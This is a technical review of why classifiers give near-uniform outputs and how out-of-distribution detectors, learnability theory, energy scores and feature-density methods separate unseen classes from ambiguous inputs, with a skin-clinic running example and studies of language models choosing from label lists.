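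Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" for each network and unfamiliar collection to measure how much information about unseen inputs the network's features retain. The oracle is a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unfamiliar images, then tested on how well it separates new images from the same two sources. An ordinary detector never sees unfamiliar examples, so they treat the oracle as the best that any detector using those features could do. They call its error, 1 minus its AUROC, irreducible. Even for the largest DINOv2 network, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

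Most feature-based detectors fell well short of the oracle, and Li and colleagues trace much of the gap to irrelevant features. They compressed the features into 32 to 256 combinations, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar collection. This improved the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and wildlife photographs, so a developer could not choose the best combinations without knowing which unseen inputs would arrive.

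### Attempts to repair the classifier

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give flat outputs for a collection of outliers, improved a CIFAR-10 classifier's detection of most of the unseen classes they tried. It didn't help with handwritten digits, which look very different from the training outliers. It also reduced accuracy on the known classes, and by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of them. Hendrycks and colleagues had found almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but they mostly fine-tuned classifiers that were already trained, whereas Li and colleagues used outliers throughout training. The loss on altered images matters in a clinic, where a classifier still needs to recognize a melanoma photographed with a new camera.

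A more direct remedy is to add an output for "none of these". A skin classifier with eight diagnoses and an "other" output could give "other" a probability of 0.9 for an unseen disease. For a badly blurred image of a known disease, it could give each diagnosis 0.12 and "other" 0.04. The two cases would then produce different probabilities, provided the network had learned what belongs under "other".

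Li and colleagues call training on examples of "other" the most natural fix, but their test shows how much it depends on the examples chosen. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other", and tested it on the remaining classes. It correctly put bottles and cans under "other", since they resemble cups, but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. The test was hard because it used only two "other" classes, and a broader selection would probably do better. Even then, a classifier trained to recognize melanoma would still have trouble with an unseen skin disease that looks more like melanoma than like any of its "other" examples.

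Larger networks and more varied training data helped, but slowly. Li and colleagues noticed a sudden improvement on ImageNet-OOD for some networks whose earlier training had included ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes. Those networks had already trained on the classes meant to be unseen, so their scores are weak evidence of how well they detect classes that are new to them.

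Broad training also helps more with images from other domains than with new classes from the same domain. When Yang and colleagues used DINOv2 features without further training, only 1.09% of images from other domains passed as known at the 95% setting, compared with 81.21% of images from held-out classes in the same domain. A skin clinic could similarly expect its system to reliably reject a photograph of a shoe but accept most images of a ninth disease. Yang and colleagues' own method trains a specialised classifier to preserve some of DINOv2's class-independent information. It lowered the pass rate for other domains by 11 to 13 percentage points with three distance-based detectors and kept classification accuracy about the same.

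Other researchers have proposed using epistemic uncertainty to detect unseen classes, because it should be higher far from a model's training data. Li and colleagues reply that this uncertainty shrinks as known data accumulate, even though unseen classes still exist. They fitted a final layer for airplanes, dogs and trucks on fixed features and tracked the uncertainty in that layer's weights. With more training images, this uncertainty fell and detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary classifier. The experiment covers only a final layer, where data can reduce uncertainty much faster than in a whole network, so the uncertainty may shrink more slowly in practice.

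Li and colleagues also object to using density by itself. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is out-of-distribution depends on

p(x | out-of-distribution) / p(x),

and the density of known inputs supplies only the denominator. In their example, the known inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the unseen ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Flagging inputs with a low known density gives an AUROC of 0.86, because it treats unusually low values as suspicious too. Simply flagging high values gives 0.92. If the unseen inputs were centred on −2 instead, flagging high values would give 0.08. Density is the safer choice when we don't know where the unseen inputs lie, even though it isn't the best one for either case.

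Density also depends on how finely a model divides its data into classes. Li and colleagues imagine a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is a hundred times rarer than each cat breed. A model of breed frequencies would therefore rate every dog as far more unusual than any cat, although the training set includes both.

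### Imperfect detectors can still be useful

Detection can still be useful despite these failures. Suppose a detector's scores for known and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width. A pass rate of 66.5% at the 95% setting then corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81, well above chance. In a clinic where 100 of every 1,000 images show unseen diseases, such a detector would flag about 34 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. A flagged image would have a 43% chance of showing an unseen disease, compared with 10% for an image picked at random, so the flags are useful for deciding which cases a dermatologist should see first. Treating the unflagged images as safe would be dangerous, because they include about 66 of the 100 unseen cases.

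Better scores also exist. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) built a detector from an input's distances to the known classes, with no constants to tune and no unfamiliar examples. They also fitted linear detectors to the features using unfamiliar images, much like the oracle. For each collection of unfamiliar images, they fitted one detector on some of its images and another only on the other collections, then scored both on the same new images from that collection.

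| Detector | AUROC, ImageNet networks | AUROC, CIFAR-100 networks |
|---|---|---|
| No unfamiliar images used in fitting | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Linear, fitted on the same unfamiliar collection | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Linear, fitted on other unfamiliar collections | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Most of the linear detector's advantage depended on examples from the same collection. Without them, it did worse on CIFAR-100 than the detector fitted without any unfamiliar images. Such examples largely helped it recognise a particular dataset. No detector could therefore be expected to match this kind of oracle without advance information about the unfamiliar images it will be tested on.

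Lee and Kang derive a formula for the loss. Let Δ be the shift in average features from the known images to one unfamiliar collection, and θ the angle between that shift and the average shift for the other collections. Measured in standard deviations of the detector's score, the separation lost by fitting on the other collections is

‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

If all unfamiliar images shifted the features in the same direction, cos θ would be 1 and there would be no loss. When detectors could use information about which class an image was near, the average cosine was only 0.42. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the useful features differ from one unseen collection to the next. But the features often contain plenty of information about novelty, since the linear detector reached 0.99 once it was given the right direction.

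The oracle's error is also a limit for only one set of features, usually those of the last layer before the logits. Earlier layers may contain information that later ones discard. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) combined outputs computed from several layers of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. With one version of CLIP, the average pass rate for unfamiliar images at the 95% setting fell from 42% to 31%. However, combining layers made little difference for transformer networks trained in the ordinary way on labelled classes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against calling the error "irreducible" than for a way to improve the classifiers that Li and colleagues mainly criticise.

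Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (*One Model, Many Behaviors*, 2026) tested whether detectors merely pick out known images that the classifier gets wrong. They ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks with the same architecture but different training. The highest class probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified known images with an AUROC of 0.91, but the AUROC fell to 0.68 when the known images were misclassified. GRAM, a detector that uses statistics from layers throughout the network, scored 0.90 in both comparisons. Its scores were no better than chance at finding misclassified images (0.50), so it was measuring something other than label uncertainty.

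GRAM therefore shows that not every detector confuses the two kinds of uncertainty. However, its average includes easy cases such as handwritten digits, and a misclassified image does not necessarily have features of several classes. For output-based scores, the evidence still favours Li and colleagues. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained with some wrong labels and found that the scores of low-confidence mistakes on known classes overlapped with those of out-of-distribution inputs. Such mistakes made up 93.2% of all errors on known inputs.

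Some apparent failures of detection come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that scored an AUROC of 0.326, worse than guessing. The test treated memos as an unseen class, but the network had trained on memos and the detector had used them as examples of normal documents. Removing memos from the training data and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.911. This mistake probably doesn't explain Li and colleagues' results, since a check of 24 standard pairings of known and unfamiliar data flagged only one, which was hard but did not contain the mistake.

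Balachandran, responding to Li and colleagues, calls the two findings complementary. In 19 correctly built tests, a linear classifier trained with labelled examples of the unseen class reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples matched it. The gap was sometimes small, as with the memos, where the linear classifier reached 0.985 and the Mahalanobis detector 0.937. It was much larger for an unseen newsgroup about Mac hardware, where the linear classifier reached 0.88 and every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

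### When detection can be learned

Experiments can show that particular detectors fail, but not that every possible detector must. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use theorems to study when detection is possible in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extending a 2022 conference paper. They call detection learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible with its available rules as it receives more examples of the known classes. The algorithm must do this for every combination of known and unseen data under consideration, without seeing any examples of the unseen data.

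Fang and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial cases, no algorithm can learn to detect unseen classes from known ones alone if any combination of known and unseen inputs is possible. Overlap between known and unseen inputs is one obstacle. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and unseen ones between 0.5 and 1.5. If 20% of new inputs are unseen, accepting everything between 0.5 and 1 as known causes errors on 10% of all inputs, and rejecting it causes errors on 40%. If 80% are unseen, the error rates swap. The training data come from the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can choose the better rule every time, however much data it has. Fang and colleagues prove a similar result for AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common unseen inputs are.

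Even without overlap, detection may not be learnable. A finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and an unseen class could lie in any of them. Fang and colleagues show that, for rules built from standard fully connected networks, detection is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that the guarantee has little practical value.

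Their positive results require stronger assumptions. If there are only finitely many possible distributions of known data, detection is learnable exactly when each distribution meets a compatibility condition, which requires a single available rule to be nearly the best both for the known inputs and for every kind of unseen input that could accompany them. The overlapping intervals fail this condition because accepting everything is best for the known inputs and rejecting everything is best for the unseen ones. Fang and colleagues conclude that images with clearly different content and style can satisfy the conditions for learning, but that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

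Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that such theorems make detection look harder than it often is. They distinguish uniform learning, where we can fix the number of examples needed in advance, from non-uniform learning, where the algorithm may keep collecting examples until it has enough. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues and strengthen one negative result, showing that even non-uniform learning can be impossible when the only assumption is that known and unseen inputs don't overlap.

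But detection becomes possible if every unseen input is more than some fixed distance τ from every possible known input. The algorithm can then accept any input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unseen input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known ones as the training examples fill the region where known inputs occur. If that region also has a limited width, we can work out in advance how many examples are needed. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without this gap when either the known or the unseen data have a smooth enough density. They suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data often have such properties.

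The number of examples needed can still be enormous. Filling a region ten times as wide as τ takes roughly ten examples along a line, a hundred in a plane and 10²⁰ with twenty independent features. A classifier can reduce this number by compressing images into fewer features, but the compression may also close the gap between known and unseen classes. In Li and colleagues' network for airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dogs lay among those of cats, so a rule that accepts everything near a training example would accept most of the dogs.

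## How often each cause produces a near-uniform output

In Li and colleagues' network, a dog whose features lie among those of cats will probably get a confident answer, so it never shows up as a near-uniform output. To judge what caused a near-uniform output, we need to know how often each kind of input produces one, and how common that kind is in use. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(unseen | flat) = u·f_u / (u·f_u + m·f_m + c·f_c).

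Here u, m and c are the shares of incoming inputs that belong to an unseen class, mix features of several known classes, and clearly belong to one known class, respectively. Each f is the fraction of inputs in the corresponding group that get a near-uniform output. If clear inputs are fifty times as common as unseen-class inputs but get near-uniform outputs a fiftieth as often, the two groups produce equally many near-uniform outputs. Most studies report average confidence or an AUROC instead of these fractions, so estimates of f are rough.

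### Confidence far from the training data

The drift towards class frequencies that Kang and colleagues observed would tend to make f_u high when the classes are balanced. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved something close to the opposite for ReLU networks, a very common type. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its weighted sum if the sum is positive, and 0 otherwise. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input, Vx + a.

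For almost any input x, the scaled input αx stays in one region once α is large enough, and the logits there are αVx + a. The gaps between the logits grow linearly with α, so the highest probability approaches 1. The proof assumes that no two classes have identical rows in V, which is very likely true of a trained network. For example, if x is already in that region, with Vx = (0.02, 0.01, 0) and a = 0, its output is near-uniform at (0.34, 0.33, 0.33). Multiplying x by 100 raises the first class's probability to 0.67, and multiplying it by 1,000 raises it above 0.9999.

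The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so Hein and colleagues note that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The result also depends on the type of network. They prove that a radial basis function network does approach the uniform output far from the data, because its logits are weighted sums of bump-shaped functions centred on the training examples, and these functions all fade to zero there.

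In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu give two reasons why softmax confidence nevertheless detects unfamiliar images moderately well. The first is that unfamiliar images produce smaller features, as Kang and colleagues also found. The second is the arrangement of the final layer's weight vectors, one for each class. In the trained networks they examined, these vectors had similar lengths and pointed in evenly spread directions. An unfamiliar image tends to activate features in unusual combinations, so its feature vector doesn't align closely with any class's weight vector. When the researchers froze the final weights in lopsided arrangements and trained the rest of a small network on three digits, accuracy stayed at about 99.5%, but the network became much worse at detecting pictures of clothing as unfamiliar.

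They combine the two effects in an approximate formula:

highest probability ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖φ‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ))),

where ‖φ‖ is the length of the feature vector and θ is its angle to the nearest class's weight vector. With ten classes, a length of 10 and a cosine of 0.9 give a highest probability of 0.9996. Halving the length and lowering the cosine to 0.5 gives 0.70. Only at a length of 3 and a cosine of 0.3 does it fall to 0.28, which is still almost three times the uniform value. The formula assumes perfectly even weights and an equal angle to every other class, so it is only a sketch, but it suggests why unfamiliar images often get lower confidence without getting a flat output.

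Both results can hold because they concern different kinds of distance. Hein and colleagues magnify an input, which lengthens its features. Pearce and colleagues replace one ordinary image with another from an unrelated collection, which usually shortens the features and turns them away from the class directions. The limits on pixel values give less protection than this suggests, however. Hein and colleagues also magnified random noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then forced the pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1. At least 98.7% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%. A clinic would rarely see such images, so the figures for ordinary pictures and unmagnified noise are more useful here:

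| Training data | Mean highest probability, known classes | Mean highest probability, unfamiliar images and noise | Uniform value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.99 | 0.46 to 0.82 | 0.10 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.98 | 0.72 to 0.73 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.83 | 0.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.75 | 0.53 to 0.61 | 0.01 |

These averages only put an upper limit on the share of near-uniform outputs. For photographs of classrooms, the CIFAR-10 network's highest probability averaged 0.74. At most a third of those outputs could have had a highest probability of 0.2 or less, because a larger share would bring the average below 0.74 even if the network had been completely certain about all the others. The true share is probably much smaller.

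The rate also varies with the kind of unseen input. When Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to give flat outputs for noise, its highest class probability on new noise fell from an average of 0.83 to 0.10, the uniform value. The average fell from 0.80 to 0.33 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100 photographs, which look much more like the training images. A single value of f_u for a classifier is therefore misleading unless we know which kinds of unseen input it will receive.

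Pearce and colleagues tested entropy as a detector of unfamiliar images on five collections of small images, where its AUROC averaged 0.884, or 11.6 percentage points below a perfect score. They attribute 7.4 of those points to unfamiliar images whose features overlap with those of known ones. The other 4.2 points come from unfamiliar images that land where softmax confidence is very high and from known images that rightly get low confidence because their classes overlap. Their known classes overlapped little, and their unfamiliar images came from unrelated collections. A skin clinic would probably see more of both kinds of overlap, because some lesions are borderline and some unseen diseases resemble known ones.

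### Clear inputs that the classifier cannot settle

An ordinary input can get a near-uniform output too. Weiss and colleagues ran a ready-made digit classifier on the 10,000 MNIST test images and looked through the 300 with the highest entropy. They judged only 18 (6%) to be possibly ambiguous. The other 282 included invalid images, which have no correct label, and clear digits for which no single class got a high probability. The researchers don't report how many there were of each.

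This is the most direct evidence on what causes high entropy, but it has limits. The researchers relied on their own judgment, and the outputs in the top 3% by entropy need not be near-uniform, since a good digit classifier is confident about almost every input. The test set was also meant to contain only digits, so unseen classes were unlikely to appear among the 300.

Handwritten digits are also unusually clear-cut. In GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments, three to five people labelled each comment, choosing from 27 emotions and "neutral". *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the comments, and that no two shared any label for 6.3%. Some of this disagreement may be carelessness, but mixed inputs are surely far more common among such comments than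 among digits, so a flat output is more likely to come from a mixed input than it would be with digits.

A classifier may give near-uniform outputs on clear inputs because its training stopped too early or because it is too simple for the task. Poor calibration can have the same effect. A common way to adjust a classifier's confidence is to divide all its logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 10, an output of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) becomes (0.44, 0.28, 0.28), as in the earlier example of features that shrank to a tenth of their length. A badly chosen temperature could flatten nearly every output without changing any top label, and someone who sees only the probabilities couldn't distinguish this from shrunken features.

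Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, argue that softmax can be overconfident about some inputs and underconfident about others, and that calibration only partly fixes this. A single temperature can't correct both errors, because it makes all outputs flatter or all outputs sharper. They also note that networks trained on imbalanced data tend to be less confident about rare classes. A clear image of a rare diagnosis could therefore get a flatter output than one of a common diagnosis, even though the rare diagnosis is one of the classifier's classes.

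When a classifier gets an input from a known class wrong, it often does so with high confidence. In one example, a CIFAR-100 network gave a wrong class a probability of 0.998 and ranked the correct class 27th. Failures on clear inputs therefore cause some near-uniform outputs and many confident mistakes, in proportions that depend on the model.

### Language models choosing from a list

A language model can act as a classifier if the user supplies a list of labels and softmax turns the model's scores for those labels into probabilities. Researchers can leave the right label off the list, or include several right ones, and see whether the output becomes more uniform. A missing label isn't quite the same as an unseen class, because the model may have learned the class in training.

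*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three commercial "decision models", which return probabilities over a list instead of text: Jev, Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. The models had to pick the software tools that a request needs, the passages that support an answer, or the human-rights articles that a case violates. When no choice on the list was correct, the highest probability still averaged between 0.49 and 0.87, depending on the model and the task. When both supporting passages were removed from a question's list, usually leaving eight wrong passages, the averages were 0.61 to 0.67. A uniform output over eight passages would give each one 0.125.

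The models could often detect that no answer fitted, but this didn't produce a flat output when "none of the above" was missing from the list. When Munot added that option to lists of randomly chosen wrong answers, the models picked it 93% to 100% of the time. When the wrong answers were closer to the topic, they picked it for 79% to 88% of the passage lists but only 7% to 37% of the legal ones. GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer 46% of the lists of randomly chosen wrong answers, counting those with and without the option together. Its results exclude the refused lists, which might have produced the flattest outputs.

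Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, suggests how this can happen. He gave Jev true-or-false questions with known probabilities and found its answers distorted in a regular way. They roughly fit a model in which Jev holds three shares, for true, false and uncertain, then drops the uncertain share and rescales the other two. With shares of 0.40 for true, 0.23 for false and 0.37 for uncertain, the output for "true" would be

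0.40 / (0.40 + 0.23) = 0.63.

If the uncertain share had been split equally between the two answers, "true" would have got about 0.58, which is closer to even. The three shares were fitted to the outputs on 92 problems and may not describe what happens inside Jev, but they show how a model could be unsure without its probabilities becoming flatter.

Models that answer questions about videos behave similarly. In *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the right answer with "none of the above". The six models whose probabilities they examined remained about as confident in their chosen option, and usually gave the new option almost no probability. On one benchmark, the models they tested chose "none of the above" for only 8% to 41% of questions. Most of these models were small, and the larger ones date from 2025 or earlier, so the strongest current models may do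 better.

*Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) reports that Jev's choice probabilities are well calibrated over 37 datasets, which is consistent with the points above. Calibration describes how often answers are right at each confidence level on a given set of questions. If the right answer is missing from every list of choices, all the answers are wrong, however confident the model is.

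Having several correct labels doesn't reliably make the output near-uniform either. In Munot's lists with two or more correct choices, the probability of the most probable correct choice was on average 55 to 74 percentage points higher than that of the least probable one. For example, one question asked which of two tennis players is older, which requires both birth dates, but all three models gave more than 0.9 to the passage with one date and less than 0.1 to the passage with the other. When Munot removed the most probable correct choice, the average probability of the next one rose from between 0.11 and 0.19 to between 0.53 and 0.71, so a low probability doesn't necessarily mean that a choice is weak.

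Two correct choices may not be equally relevant, so Munot also gave the models five identical copies of one correct choice. The right output is then uniform, with 0.2 for each copy. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 points for Jev, 37 to 77 for Liquid d1 and 51 to 79 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. On one such list, the effective number of choices was 4.2 for Jev, 3.0 for Liquid d1 and 2.0 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions usually favoured whichever copy came first. A model that doesn't give a uniform output for five identical choices is unlikely to give one every time several different labels apply.

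*Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) found the same concentration in Llama 3 models that write out several labels one after another. At each step, the model usually gave one label a probability near 1, even when it went on to name others. Larger and fine-tuned models concentrated probability more. When labelling emotions in tweets, the small base model most often gave its top label a probability of about 0.4. Between 48% and 69% of the time, the next label a model wrote was not the one it had ranked second.

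Entropy still carries some information about mixed inputs. Inoshita and colleagues asked four language models to label the same comments repeatedly and measured the entropy of their answers. Its correlation with the entropy of the human labels was only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for RoBERTa, a smaller model trained on GoEmotions itself. That fits the log-loss argument, since RoBERTa had learned from comments on which annotators disagreed. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for news sentences labelled for bias by people. Annotators agreed more on sentences where Luna and Sonnet 5 concentrated their probability, although the pattern was weaker and less regular for Qwen3-32B.

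The results differ again when a model writes a free answer. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), confidence fell as the number of valid answers rose from one to six, even though accuracy improved. But *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that measured uncertainty was lower for ambiguous questions than for questions the models got wrong, because they tended to settle on one interpretation. Probability may therefore spread out when a question has several valid answers but stay concentrated when the question is unclear.

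A language model's near-uniform output may also depend as much on how the question is asked as on the input. *Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that language models were more confident when they reasoned before choosing an answer, and that the increase was larger when the answer was wrong. *Self-ensemble* (2025) found that longer lists of answer choices made models less confident in answers they got right and more confident in those they got wrong.

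### From rates to causes

Suppose that a low-confidence flag catches 40% of unseen-class inputs and 5% of known-class inputs. These rates are illustrative, but Li and colleagues measured a miss rate close to the 60% assumed here. The table applies the rates to 10,000 inputs as unseen classes become more common.

| Share of inputs from unseen classes | Unseen inputs flagged | Known inputs flagged | Chance that a flagged input is unseen |
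|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 7% |
| 5% | 200 | 475 | 30% |
| 20% | 800 | 400 | 67% |

The classifier and the flag are the same in every row. The flag multiplies the odds of an unseen class by 40/5 = 8, whatever the starting odds. If 1% of inputs belong to an unseen class, the odds rise from 1:99 to 8:99, so a flagged input is still much more likely to belong to a known class. In the skin competition, where about a quarter of the test images showed unseen diagnoses, 73% of the images flagged this way would show one. That percentage would be lower in a clinic that sees few unlisted diseases.

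The known inputs in the table include both mixed and clear ones. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 inputs are unseen, 50 are mixed and 900 are clear, and that the flag catches 40% of the unseen inputs, 40% of the mixed ones and 3% of the clear ones. It then flags 20 unseen, 20 mixed and 27 clear inputs. The 47 known inputs among these are again about 5% of all known inputs. Clear inputs are rarely flagged, but they are so common that they form the largest flagged group. Someone who assumed that every flagged input was either unseen or mixed would be wrong 40% of the time.

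Low confidence is also broader than near-uniformity. With eight diagnoses, an output that gives melanoma and keratosis 0.48 each could trigger a low-confidence flag, although a uniform output would give every class 0.125. A flag for near-uniform outputs alone would catch fewer inputs of every kind, and how strongly it indicated an unseen class would depend on the ratio between the rates at which it caught unseen and known inputs. If 1% of all inputs were unseen and the flag caught 4% of those and 0.1% of known ones, a flagged input would have a 29% chance of being unseen. If it caught 1% and 0.5% instead, the chance would be 2%. The averages in these studies don't show which ratio is more realistic.

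A clinic could measure how often each cause occurs with its own classifier by repeating what Weiss and colleagues did with the digits. It would collect the cases with near-uniform outputs, ask dermatologists to establish the diagnosis and check the image, and count how many were unseen, mixed or clear. This would give the mix of causes directly, without estimating the six quantities in the formula. The clinic would need to repeat the count whenever its camera, patients or classifier changed, since any of these could change the rates.

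## Whether measurements inside one network separate the two causes

By counting past cases, a clinic can learn how often each cause produces near-uniform outputs, but not which cause applies to a particular image. A measurement inside the classifier might identify the cause with little extra computation, since the network already computes features and logits for every image.

### The common level of the logits

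Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (9, 9, 9) and (0, 0, 0) both give three classes a probability of 1/3 each. The natural logarithm of the sum of the logits' exponentials also depends on their common level, and is 10.1 for (9, 9, 9) and 1.1 for (0, 0, 0). This number would distinguish the two causes if equally high logits meant that an image had features of all three classes and equally low logits meant that it had features of none.

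*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) gives a reason to think that measurements inside one network might separate the two causes. It interprets exp(z_k), where z_k is the logit for class k, as proportional to π_k f_k(x), the numerator in Bayes' rule. The sum of the exponentials is then proportional to the mixture density f(x), and softmax is Bayes' rule, where that density cancels. On this reading, any classifier's logits already contain an estimate of how common an input is.

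Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, built a detector on this idea. Their energy score is

E(x) = −ln(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)),

and the detector flags inputs with high energy as unfamiliar. Logits of (0, 0, 0) have an energy of −1.1 and therefore look less familiar than (9, 9, 9), with −10.1. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 network gave its top class a probability of 1.00 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 for a house number, but the energies were −11.2 and −7.1. They compared the two scores on six collections of unfamiliar images, with thresholds that let 95% of known images pass. An average of 51% of the unfamiliar images passed with the highest probability, and 33% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell for house numbers and textures.

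Ordinary training doesn't fix the common level of the logits, which weakens it as a way to separate the two causes. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) notes that this level can vary freely from input to input. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, so a network that gives borderline lesions logits of (9, 9, 9) has the same loss as one that gives them (0, 0, 0).

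The way networks learn may even remove the useful variation. Suppose the logits are (0, 0, 0) and the first class is correct. The loss then pushes the first logit up by 2/3 of a step and each of the others down by 1/3. These changes always sum to zero. Under plain gradient descent, the updates to the final layer's weights and biases also sum to zero across classes. If the weights and biases themselves sum to roughly zero at the start, they therefore stay that way, and every image's logits sum to roughly zero too. A clear image might then get (6, −3, −3), with an energy of −6.0, and an image that could be either of two classes might get (3, 3, −6), with an energy of −3.7. But near-uniform logits that sum to zero must be close to (0, 0, 0), whatever the image shows. In such a network, energy could still separate clear images from unfamiliar ones, but it would be almost no help in identifying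 the cause of a near-uniform output. The house-number example doesn't contradict this, because both of its outputs were confident.

When the common level does vary, the cause may be unrelated to familiarity. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. Shifts in the logits gave some items extreme energies, which spread to neighbouring items because the detector averages energy over the links. The researchers added penalties to the training loss that keep the length of the logit vector and the sum of its entries similar from item to item. In three tests with held-out classes, the share of unseen-class items that passed as known fell from 31% to 29%, from 37% to 29%, and from 36% to 25%.

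Developers who have a collection of outliers can set the energy level directly. Liu, Owens and colleagues fine-tuned a network with a penalty for energy that was too high on known images or too low on outliers. The average share of unfamiliar images that passed as known fell to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. If the training set also contained borderline lesions, this penalty would push them towards flat outputs with low energy, such as (9, 9, 9). A doctor would need that pattern, but Liu, Owens and colleagues did not test for it on a separate set of ambiguous images.

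*TriScore* (2026) reports that some classes get larger logits whatever the input, so it subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses the average gap between the highest logit and the rest. That gap is 0 for both logits (9, 9, 9) and logits (0, 0, 0), so this score can't separate them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) finds that the ranking of three scores, highest probability, highest logit and energy, changes from one network to another.

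All these scores also depend on how the final layer uses the features. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove that if known and unseen inputs have nearly the same features along the directions the final layer responds to, their energies will be nearly the same, however much their features differ in other directions. This is a good reason to measure the features themselves.

### Density for unfamiliarity, entropy for ambiguity

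*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) uses two measurements from one network. The method, DDU, treats low feature density as a sign of an unfamiliar input and high softmax entropy as a sign of an ambiguous one. It resembles Dubuisson and Masson's two reject rules from 1993, but measures density on learned features.

The method first constrains the network so that its features roughly preserve the distances between inputs. If two inputs are a distance d apart, their features should be between K_L·d and K_U·d apart, where K_L and K_U are fixed positive constants. The lower limit prevents different inputs from having the same features, and the upper limit prevents small changes to an image from changing its features too much.

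Two design choices make a network more likely to preserve distances between inputs. Residual connections add a layer's input x to its result g(x), so the next layer receives x + g(x) and the original information can pass through. Spectral normalisation caps how much g can stretch distances. If g stretches them by a factor of at most 0.5, two inputs 10 units apart will be between 5 and 15 units apart after the layer. In their digit experiment, Mukhoti and colleagues set the cap on each layer's weights at 3, which worked best in validation. With a cap above 1, g(x) could cancel x, so the constraint does not guarantee that distances survive.

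They then train the network with the usual cross-entropy loss. Afterwards, they pass the training images through it once and record the features from the last convolutional layer. For each class k, they compute the average feature vector μ_k, the covariance matrix Σ_k, which describes how the features vary around that average, and the class's share π_k of the training data. This gives one Gaussian per class, and the density of a new image with features φ is

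q(φ) = π₁ N(φ; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(φ; μ_K, Σ_K),

where N(φ; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density at φ. No unfamiliar images are necessary for any of this. For each new image, the method reads the density before the entropy:

| Feature density | Softmax entropy | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Clear image of a known class |
| High | High | Ambiguous image of a known class |
| Low | Any value | Unfamiliar image, whose probabilities deserve no trust |

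The Gaussians could also supply the class probabilities through Bayes' rule, in place of softmax, but Mukhoti and colleagues prove that the densities that fit the features best need not give the best probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the two methods were about equally accurate, but the calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) was 4.1% with the Gaussians and 2.2% with softmax.

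### The Dirty-MNIST test

To test this separation, Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, in which half the images are ordinary handwritten digits and half come from Ambiguous-MNIST, their set of images that fall between digits. They trained three networks on it and used pictures of clothing as the unseen classes.

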